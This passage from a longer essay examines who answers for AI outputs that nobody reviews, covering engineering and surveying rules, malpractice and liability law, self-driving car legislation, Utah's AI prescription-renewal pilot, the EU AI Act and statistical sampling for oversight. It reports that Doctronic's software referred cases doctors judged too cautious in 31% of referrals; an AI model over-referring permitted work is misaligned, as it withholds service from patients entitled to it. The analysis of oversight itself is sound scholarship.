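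This reply supports a different job from the one most AI guidance describes. An engineer can best mention the lorries before the software starts, and if she does, she may have nothing to add at the end. NSPE's insistence on involvement from the beginning therefore fits her remaining advantage better than a final inspection does, even if it looks old-fashioned when a machine can finish a design in minutes. Her advantage will shrink if clients start telling the software about the lorries themselves.

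The signer can also refuse to sign. A client in a hurry may want to build from plans that would endanger the neighbours, but the engineer's code puts public safety first. Refusing to seal such plans requires independence and some courage, but not superior skill at design. Software could have rules against producing them, but its owner can change the rules, whereas a client can't release an engineer from her duty to the public.

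Refusal also helps with ordinary errors, because the reviewer can reject an output without replacing it with her own. The reviewer described earlier picks out 120 of the machine's 300 errors but wrongly objects to 194 correct outputs. If she substitutes her own answers, the number of errors rises to 374. If she instead sends these 314 cases to a specialist who gets 10% of them wrong, the total falls to about 211, made up of the 180 errors she missed and about 31 from the specialist. Referral delays the 194 cases that were already right, but it lets a reviewer who performs worse than the machine improve the result, provided that someone else performs better than the machine.

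### Signing without inspecting

Some professional rules already let people take responsibility for work that nobody has inspected. The clearest example is the RICS standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), in force since 9 March 2026. Normally, a qualified surveyor must accept responsibility by name for using an AI output. She or someone she supervises must prepare a written decision that states any concerns about the output's reliability and whether it is fit for its purpose. If it isn't, the client must be told.

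However, when a firm uses AI to produce outputs automatically or in large numbers, the standard accepts that scrutinising each one is generally "neither necessary nor proportionate". The firm must regularly examine random samples, and it remains accountable for every output. A firm that produced 10,000 valuations a year and examined 200 would still be accountable for the 9,800 that nobody had examined.

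Sampling depends on the firm being able to recognise a bad valuation. If its surveyors are less accurate than the software, comparing the sample with their own valuations will show how often the two disagree, but not which is wrong. Later sale prices would be a better test. The standard also makes the firm accountable for these outputs without requiring a named surveyor to accept each one. The firm's policies must set out the responsibilities of everyone involved in using AI, but a client with a complaint might still have trouble finding a person to answer it.

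Formal Opinion 512 gives lawyers some of the same freedom. A lawyer who has read a small set of contracts and found a tool's summaries of them accurate may not need to read the whole collection that the tool goes on to summarise. She can sign for the process when the task is repetitive, but she must still read every case she cites to a court.

Engineering codes would need larger changes. North Carolina would have to stop requiring that engineers be able to reproduce an output, and instead require that they be able to verify it or have evidence that the software is reliable for that kind of design. NCEES would have to say whether testing the tool counts as an independent check, since its current wording seems to mean a check of each output. NSPE would have to explain what direction and control mean when no person made the engineering decisions.

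Boards do revise these rules. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024) explains that until May 2024, an engineer in North Carolina could be in responsible charge only of her own employees' work. The board widened the rule after years of discussion. The change let her take responsibility for the work of more people, who can explain their decisions to her, so extending the rule to software that nobody reviews would be a bigger step.

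One way to take that step is to build on the rule that lets a coordinating engineer seal a whole project, which works because a qualified engineer has sealed every segment. NSPE also thinks that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If a board combined the two ideas, which NSPE has not proposed, a licensed engineer could answer for the design software, and the coordinator could rely on her the way coordinators now rely on the engineer who sealed the drainage plans. The board would also need to give that engineer a different seal, so that a building official could see that she had tested the software and that nobody had examined the drawings.

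## What does the law require when the machine does better and nobody reviews?

Courts decide whether an injured patient gets paid, even where a licensing board lets a professional sign for work that nobody inspected. A clinic could be sued whether it overrules the software or relies on it. If its doctor overrules the software and misses a tumour, the family can argue that she should have trusted the more accurate reader. If the clinic sends out the software's reading unchecked and the tumour is missed, they can argue that a doctor should have looked.

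Both complaints depend on the *standard of care*, the level of care the law requires from a reasonable person doing that job. A professional who falls below it and causes harm has been negligent.

### Must a doctor use the better machine?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict that American malpractice law will require doctors to use diagnostic software once it is demonstrably better than they are. Doctors could long defend themselves by showing that they had done what other doctors customarily did. Many states have since weakened or dropped that defence, and by 2009 almost half of them judged doctors on whether they had taken reasonable care.

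Under that test, a whole profession can be negligent. In 1974, Washington's supreme court held that a patient under 40 should have had a glaucoma test, although eye doctors didn't routinely test people that young, because the test was cheap and could prevent serious harm. Few courts followed that decision directly, but the standard can change quickly without such a ruling. In 1910, a court heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928, another court had accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be evidence of negligence.

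Froomkin and colleagues expect software to become the standard even faster than the X-ray did, because a small clinic can send its scans to a remote service instead of buying a machine. Once that happens, a doctor who relies on the software meets the legal standard, while one who overrules it takes a "terrible malpractice risk". The jury experiments suggest that doctors may already face this pressure to agree with the software.

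The law can also settle on a technology too early. Early studies of electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, suggested it would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined those predictions, but Froomkin and colleagues report that courts kept finding doctors negligent over fetal monitoring. Software that looks better than doctors in its first trials could become compulsory in the same way.

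### The closed loop

Froomkin and colleagues think that if their prediction comes true, patients will at first benefit from more accurate diagnoses. But they worry that hospitals will later train and employ fewer diagnosticians if they have a legal and financial reason to leave diagnosis to the software. The records that engineers use to train the next version would then consist mostly of the software's own diagnoses. If the software consistently misreads some set of symptoms and doctors treat patients accordingly, there may be no data pointing to a better diagnosis, and perhaps nobody able to notice the problem.

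They would therefore change the law before this happens. They consider protecting doctors who overrule the software, except in cases of gross negligence, but fear that doctors would then overrule it too often. They prefer to define the standard of care as the software plus meaningful review by a physician. They accept that "meaningful" is vague and that the rule would be expensive, and they leave the details to the courts.

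Requiring review in the earlier example would add errors as well as salary costs. The reviewer raised the number of errors in 10,000 scans from 300 to 374, so the requirement would harm 74 more patients. In return, the developer would get 120 cases in which she was right and the software was wrong, but they would be mixed with 194 in which she was wrong and the software was right. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out later what each patient had.

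If the clinic does learn its patients' later outcomes, it can train the software on them directly, and much of the case for reviewing every scan disappears. Froomkin and colleagues recognise that this is possible, but say that few databases link scans to later outcomes. Their argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. A missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually, whoever read the scan. But if every patient with certain symptoms gets the same drug, nobody can learn from the records that another drug would have worked better.

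Doctors' opinions could also be useful even if they don't review finished work. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes. A hospital could therefore have reason to collect independent diagnoses from doctors for a sample of patients.

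### Why a better average may not create a duty

Berz disagrees with the prediction itself. She argues that a doctor isn't obliged to use a machine or follow its recommendations just because it is statistically better.

She is writing about English law, which gives more weight to professional opinion. Under the test from *Bolam*, a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in that case was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors had not given him relaxant drugs or restrained him. He lost because responsible doctors at the time differed over whether to do either. The 1997 *Bolitho* case made explicit that the opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that new research or technology has made indefensible.

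A patient might therefore argue that it is illogical to ignore software that makes fewer errors. Berz replies that software can be more accurate than the average doctor without being more accurate than the doctor in question. The software may also do worse for patients who are rare in its training data, and a clinician usually can't tell how closely those data resemble her own patients. Berz also thinks negligence depends on what was reasonable for the particular patient, and that average accuracy is only one consideration.

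She proposes that a duty can arise only if three conditions are met. Regulators must have approved the software, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the English health service, must have endorsed it. Doctors must also have enough information about it. Before a clinic adopts the software, they need to know what it is for, where its training data came from and where it performs badly, which Berz calls *pre-deployment transparency*. Once it is in use, they also need *post-deployment interpretability*, which means being able to understand in clinical terms why it reached a particular result. The software might show which features of a growth raised its estimate, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data.

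If a tool meets the first set of conditions, Berz would expect a doctor to use it or explain why not. Acceptable reasons include the patient's refusal or a case outside what the software was designed for, but not a general feeling of unease. A duty to follow a particular recommendation requires the second stage as well. So Berz disagrees less with Froomkin and colleagues about software that is approved, endorsed and easy to interpret than about software that is merely accurate.

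Her requirement for an explanation of each result seems too strict. Berz points out that doctors rely on drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because regulators have applied clear standards of safety and effectiveness. If large trials showed that a program reliably found more tumours in patients like those at the clinic, it is unclear why a doctor should be free to disregard a reading just because it came without an explanation. An explanation is more useful when the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the reading, such as a mark on the image that might be dust on the scanner. Even then, Berz acknowledges, explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

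### When the records are missing

A family suing over a misread scan normally has to prove that somebody was negligent and that the negligence caused the harm, which is hard if the clinic didn't keep proper records.

Berz thinks English courts can deal with part of this problem under existing law. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not carried out noise assessments that the law required, so when a worker sued, the court judged his evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing call log didn't count against the defendant, because the defendant had no duty to keep it.

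If a clinic has a duty to record the software's output and its doctor's response but fails to do so, a court may draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the clinic's case. The family must still prove their case, but the clinic gains less from having kept no records. In the earlier example of the manager who never checked the software's error rate, good records would also help a court estimate the chance that a check would have prevented a particular error.

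An adverse inference can't help a family if the clinic kept perfect records that show it did everything right.

### Judging people by the machine's standard

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, goes further than either Berz or Froomkin and colleagues. Courts have traditionally compared a defendant with a hypothetical reasonable person. Abbott argues that once computers are safer than people and it is practical to use them instead, courts should ask what a computer would have done.

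In the earlier example, doctors misread 50 of 1,000 scans, and the software would have read 40 of those 50 correctly. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the clinic pays only for errors that a reasonably careful doctor would have avoided. Under Abbott's rule, it might have to pay for all 40, however careful its doctors were. Abbott would still let people read scans or drive cars, but their best efforts might not protect them from liability.

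Abbott points out that the law already holds people to standards they can't meet. A naturally clumsy person has to pay for the harm he causes even if he was trying hard, because his neighbours are hurt just as badly. Everyone would likewise fall short of a standard set by a sufficiently good computer, however hard they tried.

His rule would give clinics a strong reason to adopt better software, and it would also give their doctors a strong reason never to disagree with it. A doctor who follows the software when it is wrong has still done what the computer would have done, but one who wrongly overrules it has not. Froomkin and colleagues want the law to resist this pressure to defer.

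Suppose NICE has endorsed the clinic's software, but the software can't explain why it flagged one scan. The doctor studies the scan and wrongly decides that the flag is a false alarm. Froomkin and colleagues would expect a court applying unreformed American law to rule for the patient. On Berz's account, the doctor had no duty to follow an output she couldn't interpret, and she should win if she had a clinical reason for her decision. Under Abbott's rule, she would lose even if her reason was good.

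They disagree about whether the standard of care should measure a doctor's results or her reasons. Results are the better measure of the clinic's decision to buy or reject the software, because that decision affects thousands of patients and average accuracy is good evidence of what will happen to them. Berz's concern for reasons is more convincing when a doctor is dealing with one patient and has noticed something the software may have missed. Courts could hold the clinic to a demanding standard when it chooses a system, while allowing the doctor to depart from the system's advice for reasons she can explain.

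### Who pays when nobody was negligent?

The remaining question is who pays when the clinic follows the better machine and nobody checks its output. A court might use any of several rules:

- *Negligence* makes a person or firm pay for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care.
- *Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work.
- *Product liability* makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product.
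- *Strict liability* makes someone pay even if they were not at fault.

In the no-fault case, the clinic tested and monitored software that does better than its doctors, but the software missed a tumour. The patient's family may get nothing under the first three. No one was negligent, so the clinic has no employee's wrong to answer for. The software isn't an employee either. Berz notes that it is a company's proprietary tool, which the clinic doesn't control as it controls its staff, though another scholar, Phillip Morgan, has proposed a statute that would extend vicarious liability to AI. And a program that misreads 3% of scans isn't obviously defective if doctors misread 5%. Froomkin and colleagues add that American courts may have to decide whether diagnostic software is a product or a service, which matters because claims over defective products often don't require proof of fault.

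In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) argues that existing fault rules can protect accident victims and that more drastic proposals to replace them are unnecessary. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from some accidents, such as a heavy object falling from a warehouse onto someone. Casey would make fault simpler to determine by letting "the robot speak for itself". Berz is less hopeful about applying the original doctrine to medical software. Good systems also make mistakes, so an error alone doesn't show negligence, and control is often split between a developer, a hospital and a doctor.

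Better methods of finding fault would help families who are the victims of hidden carelessness. They can't help a family when there was none.

*Just Strict Liability* argues that someone who hands a task to a machine should pay for the resulting harm even if handing it over was reasonable. It says people owe one another a kind of care that involves perceiving and responding as a human would. Someone who delegates this to a machine can no longer provide it, and so fails the other person even when the delegation is sensible. If that is right, the clinic can't claim to have done nothing wrong. But like the argument for a right to a human decision, this one fits a conversation about treatment better than the reading of a scan.

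A simpler argument for strict liability is that whoever runs the service can spread the cost of its errors. If the software misreads 30 scans in 1,000 and each error costs $1,000, the clinic could compensate every victim by adding $30 to the price of a scan. Without strict liability, those 30 patients bear the whole cost of the errors while the other 970 benefit from the more accurate service.

Abbott objects that strict liability for machines can discourage people from using them. Suppose that carelessness causes 10 of the doctors' 50 errors in 1,000 scans, and that damages are $1,000 per error. If clinics pay only for negligence, relying on doctors costs this clinic $10,000. If the supplier has to pay for all 30 of the software's errors and passes on the cost, relying on software costs the clinic $30,000, although 20 fewer patients get a wrong result. Abbott would therefore make a supplier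 pay only for negligence if it can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person.

That would remove the penalty on software, but it would leave most victims unpaid. The penalty exists because the law treats doctors and software differently, so it would also disappear if the clinic had to pay for every error, whoever made it. Doctors' errors would then cost the clinic $50,000 in damages, and the software's errors $30,000. This would be a large change for medicine, where patients have usually had to prove negligence, and insurers would need a way to distinguish misread scans from those on which nobody could have seen the disease.

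### Cars that drive themselves

The United Kingdom has passed a law about machines whose work nobody checks. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is its "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she generally can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives, such as speeding or careless driving. Instead, a company designated as the car's "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how it drives, and regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right or withdraw the car's authorisation.

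The user-in-charge still has duties she can carry out, such as insuring the car and taking over when the car gives her adequate warning. If she ignores the warning, she loses her immunity once the time allowed for taking over runs out. This arrangement avoids making her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a machine she had little control over.

The Act requires the government to set safety principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than being slightly better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

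Compensation is covered separately by an earlier Act, from 2018. The insurer of an automated vehicle pays people injured while it is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or a missed update caused the crash. Under a similar rule for medical software, the family would receive compensation first, and the clinic, the developer and their insurers would argue about the cause afterwards.

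The government plans to have the 2024 Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027, with earlier permits for trials of taxi and bus services. On that timetable, private motorists can't yet rely on the immunity, so there is no evidence of how well the arrangement works in practice.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

In medicine, a company can accept responsibility by contract before any law requires it. In 2018, the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether she needs to see a specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software detected the disease in about 87% of patients who had it and correctly cleared about 91% of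 those who didn't.

Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended. The clinic remains responsible for using it on suitable patients and for what happens after the result. The American Medical Association adopted the same division as policy in 2019, saying that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability when a system fails or misdiagnoses a patient. The product is in commercial use and has had its own American billing code since 2021.

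The arrangement suits a product that answers one well-defined question, because both sides can tell whether the clinic used it properly. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that helps with whatever a doctor asks. A company that accepts liability also won't necessarily pay for every error. A family may still have to show that the software fell short of some standard, and the company must have enough money or insurance to pay.

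### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a system with less federal regulation behind it. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI can renew existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in these decisions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

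A patient answers questions online, and the software either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the software is supposed to handle renewals in that class by itself.

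In the latest accounts, the pilot still relied on doctors, although early headlines described a system working without them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the pilot remains in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written after the state published five months of results in May, also describes doctors as still involved.

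TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports those results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory test, about the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious. Without review, for every 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor wanted to look into further and referred about 87 that the doctors thought it could have handled.

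Those 65 renewals weren't necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had earlier reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But Fierce Healthcare points out that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

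The pilot also can't show that the software is better than doctors, because it measures how often the software agrees with them. The same is true of an earlier company test in which the software matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases.

Reviewing 250 renewals also reveals little about rare failures. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that none appeared in the first 250. A state that stops the reviews at that point needs another way to detect such mistakes.

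It is also unclear who would pay if Doctronic's AI harmed a patient. The company has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But physicians aren't liable for every mistake, so a patient harmed by an error that a careful doctor might also have made could get nothing. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its AI injures someone, TechTarget reports. As long as a practitioner authorises each renewal, a patient at least knows whom to complain about. The contract needs to be clearest about the later phases, when no practitioner authorises each renewal.

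Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it had begun, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state has instead extended the approach. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state had pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and that two large health systems (Intermountain and University of Utah Health) had signed on.

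### Oversight and compensation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

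These duties don't generally require a person to review each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Oversight measures have to match a system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. A clinic could therefore argue that a manager who tracks the software's errors and can switch it off is overseeing it, even if she never opens a scan. No court has yet decided whether that is enough.

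Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Berz gives. An amending law postponed them shortly before then, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Berz reads the Act as placing most diagnostic software in the second group.

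The AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and doesn't set up a scheme to compensate people. The new Product Liability Directive does more to help injured people get compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.

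The injured person's claim still depends on a defect, and one wrong reading doesn't prove that there was one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer of the clinic's software will say that nobody is entitled to expect perfection from software that outperforms doctors. A patient might reply that she was entitled to software that could recognise her type of tumour, especially if a rival product could. Outperforming doctors on average helps the developer's case, but it doesn't settle whether the software should have done better on this scan.

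### Can the law demand oversight that people can't give?

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which, on the available evidence, people can't do reliably. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for a government to adopt a bad algorithm, because a human is supposedly there to correct it, and by letting the agency and the vendor blame that human when the algorithm fails.

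The experiments on human review suggest that the first part of his argument is at least as strong when the machine is good. The second part changes slightly. If the software is good, the clinic doesn't need a reviewer to make it look acceptable, but it can still blame her if something goes wrong. The same objection applies to Froomkin and colleagues' proposal, because a law can require a doctor to review every diagnosis without making her review meaningful.

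A defender of the European rules can answer that these duties fall mainly on the provider and the clinic rather than the reviewer. The provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and the clinic has to choose capable people and support them. The Product Liability Directive could add to the pressure on the provider, since a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Article 14 probably counts as such a rule once it applies. For diagnostic software, the new liability rules take effect about 20 months before the oversight duties do.

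This addresses Green's worry about blame better than his worry about ability. A law can make the provider responsible for designing effective oversight, but it can't guarantee that an effective design exists. For example, telling doctors about automation bias may not protect them from it.

Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before going ahead. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. A regulator could ask the same of a clinic. If the evidence showed that checking each scan added errors, the clinic would have to propose oversight that its staff could actually perform.

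## What can an accountable person do instead of reviewing each output?

A clinic whose doctors can't improve the software's readings still needs somebody in control of the software. Many of the ideas about how that could work come from the debate over weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" of these weapons, but policymakers had no detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

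A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds, reliably rather than by luck, to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that reads scans could go wrong in the same way if most of the cancer patients in its training data had been scanned on the same machine.

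The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the army alone is responsible for how it is used, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition because no one person understands both.

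Neither condition requires anyone to review each output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome from far away in time and place, while someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" without being in control. In one of their examples, pilots normally obey a collision-avoidance system in an emergency because they have no time to think. The pilot's main duty is to establish before she flies that the plane's systems will let her do what she ought to do, or to have someone check for her, and the designers should make that check feasible. The clinic's manager can't judge a reading, but she can find out beforehand when to trust the software's readings.

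Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that the relevant reasons often don't settle what a system should do. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. The clinic has this problem when it decides how readily the software should flag a scan. If the software flags more scans, it misses fewer cancers but frightens more healthy people. Sensible people disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more cancer, and the software can't track an answer that the reasons don't settle.

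The objection shows that tracking can't fully determine how software ought to behave. Somebody therefore has to choose the setting, and the manager can do that. She can defend her choice to a patient even if another clinic reasonably chose differently.

### Overseeing the process

People who run AI agents in business give similar advice. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." ITPro adds that the named person must be able to change or suspend the work.

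The clinic's manager would start by writing down which version of the software may read which scans, from which machines and for which patients, and what happens to the results. Permissions can differ between tasks within one job. In ITPro's example, an agent that handles invoices may settle a small discrepancy by itself, but a change to a supplier's bank details needs verification outside the agent's control.

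Next, she tests the software on the clinic's own past scans of patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed. She compares its errors with the doctors', separately for each group of patients and each type of error. Once the software is in use, she has people examine a random sample of its readings. She also follows what happens to patients, because a cancer that appears a year after a clear scan may show an error that nobody could see at the time.

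Some scans should go to a person from the start, such as those that are blurred, come from a new machine, or belong to a patient whose symptoms don't fit a clear result. The manager also needs to know whether the people who review them are paying attention. The manager can't tell this from their approval rate alone. Hvizdalova suspects a rubber stamp when people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of the work of a machine that is right 99% of the time. A better test is to slip in some readings that the manager knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject.

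The manager also decides in advance what would make her stop the software. When someone finds an error, she looks for others like it. For example, if the software missed a tumour behind a collarbone, she has somebody re-read the other scans of that area taken since the last software update.

### How many outputs does she have to sample?

Suppose the manager checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the software's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, she needs the limit at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

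(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, she can say that the error rate is below about 1%. She needs about 3,000 clean checks to show that it is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

Software that meets the limit can still fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without an error. If one error turns up, the manager needs about 4,750 checks in all, with no further errors, to establish the same limit.

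The clinic's software, which misreads 3% of scans, will rarely read a long series of scans without an error. A sample of 200 would typically contain six errors, but that result is compatible with any true rate from about 1.1% to 6.4%, a range that includes the doctors' 5%. With 60 errors in a sample of 2,000, the range narrows to about 2.3% to 3.8%, so the manager can be fairly confident that the software is better than the doctors.

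She can detect a serious rise in the error rate with smaller samples. Suppose she checks 200 scans a month and stops the software if she finds 12 or more errors. While the error rate stays at 3%, she will stop it unnecessarily about one month in 50. If the rate doubles to 6%, she has slightly more than a 50% chance of stopping it each month, so she will probably stop it within two or three months.

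A random sample also gives little information about small groups. If 1% of patients have a rare condition, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if the software read all 30 correctly, its error rate for that group could be nearly 10%. The manager can deliberately sample more of these patients, provided she knows which groups to worry about.

As a machine improves, the manager needs more checks to demonstrate its accuracy, and each check is less likely to find an error. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) describes a similar problem, the adoption paradox, in which the more capable AI becomes, the harder it is to justify the discipline needed to oversee it. Its proposed way of organising teams of people and AI hasn't been tested in the field. If a hundred clinics use the same software, they can share the work by checking 30 scans each for a combined sample of 3,000, though that sample won't reveal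 a fault in one clinic's scanner.

### When the checker is weaker than the machine

These calculations assume that the person checking a reading can tell whether it is right. The reviewer described earlier often can't. She catches 40% of the software's errors and wrongly objects to 2% of its correct readings, so in 10,000 scans she flags 314, of which the software misread only 120, and she misses another 180 errors.

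Her flags make up 3.1% of the scans, which is close to the true error rate of 3%, but only by coincidence. If the software were perfect, she would still flag 2%. If its error rate doubled to 6%, she would flag 240 errors and 188 correct readings, or 4.3% of the scans, so her flags would rise by only about a third. In a monthly sample of 200, that is a rise from about six flags to about nine, which the manager could easily mistake for chance.

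The 3/*n* rule also fails, because it applies only when the checks find no errors, and a reviewer would wrongly object to about 60 of 3,000 outputs from a perfect machine. Even a reviewer who never raised a false alarm but missed 60% of errors would need 7,500 clean checks, instead of 3,000, to show that the error rate was below 0.1%.

If the manager knew exactly how often the reviewer was wrong, she could calculate the software's error rate, *e*, from the share of scans flagged. That share is 0.02 + 0.38*e*, so if 3.14% of scans are flagged, *e* is 3%. But to measure the reviewer's mistakes, she needs scans with known answers, and she could use those to test the software directly.

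### Other ways to find errors

Later outcomes are often the best substitute for a checker's opinion, because they don't depend on anybody's skill at reading scans. However, a patient whose scan the software flagged has more tests and soon gets an answer, while a patient it wrongly cleared goes home, and her cancer may appear years later at another hospital. A clinic that counts only its own follow-up tests will learn about the software's false alarms but not its missed cancers, so it also needs records from other hospitals.

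The manager can also check the readings with an independent method, such as a different type of scan or a second program. Suppose two programs each misread 3% of scans and the result is always yes or no. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 9 scans in 10,000, and nearly every error will produce a disagreement. But if both programs were trained on the same data and share half their errors, both will be wrong on 150 scans in 10,000, and their agreement will make those readings look more reliable than they are.

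A panel may be able to judge the machine even if each member is less accurate than it is. If three doctors each misread 5% of scans and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 0.7%, below the software's 3%. But some scans mislead everyone, and if all three doctors misread the same 1%, the majority will be wrong at least that often. A panel also needs three readings per scan, so the clinic could use one to check a sample but not all its work.

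For some tasks, a machine can supply a formal proof that its output meets a specification. Every step of the proof follows from stated rules, so a small, well-tested program can check it, however capable the machine that found it. Someone still has to make sure that the specification is right. If it requires only that a sorting program return names in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list will meet it. The specification must also require that no name goes missing. Nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for judging that a scan shows no tumour.

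### How laboratories release results that nobody has inspected

Hospital laboratories already do something close to process oversight. Staff traditionally looked over each result from a blood analyser before sending it to the doctor. Many laboratories now use *autoverification*, in which software checks each result against a list of rules, releases those that pass and holds the rest for a person to review.

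*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system of 359 rules for 60 tests that Zhongshan Hospital set up in 2012. The rules hold back a result if the analyser raised an alarm or if the value is outside the range the analyser can measure. They also hold back results that are dangerously high or low, fall outside set limits, conflict with other tests on the same sample or differ too much from the patient's previous result.

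The comparison with the previous result, called a *delta check*, can catch errors not caused by the measurement, such as a mix-up between two patients' samples. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* gives 8.5% as the limit for a change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. If a patient's last result was 7.0, the software will hold back a new one above about 7.6 or below about 6.4. It can't make this check on a patient's first test.

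When a result breaks a rule, the person who takes over learns why. The system in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* sends the result to a specialist and shows which rule it broke. In *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, the software marks a report green and sends it out if every test passes. If any test fails, it marks the report red and shows the cause.

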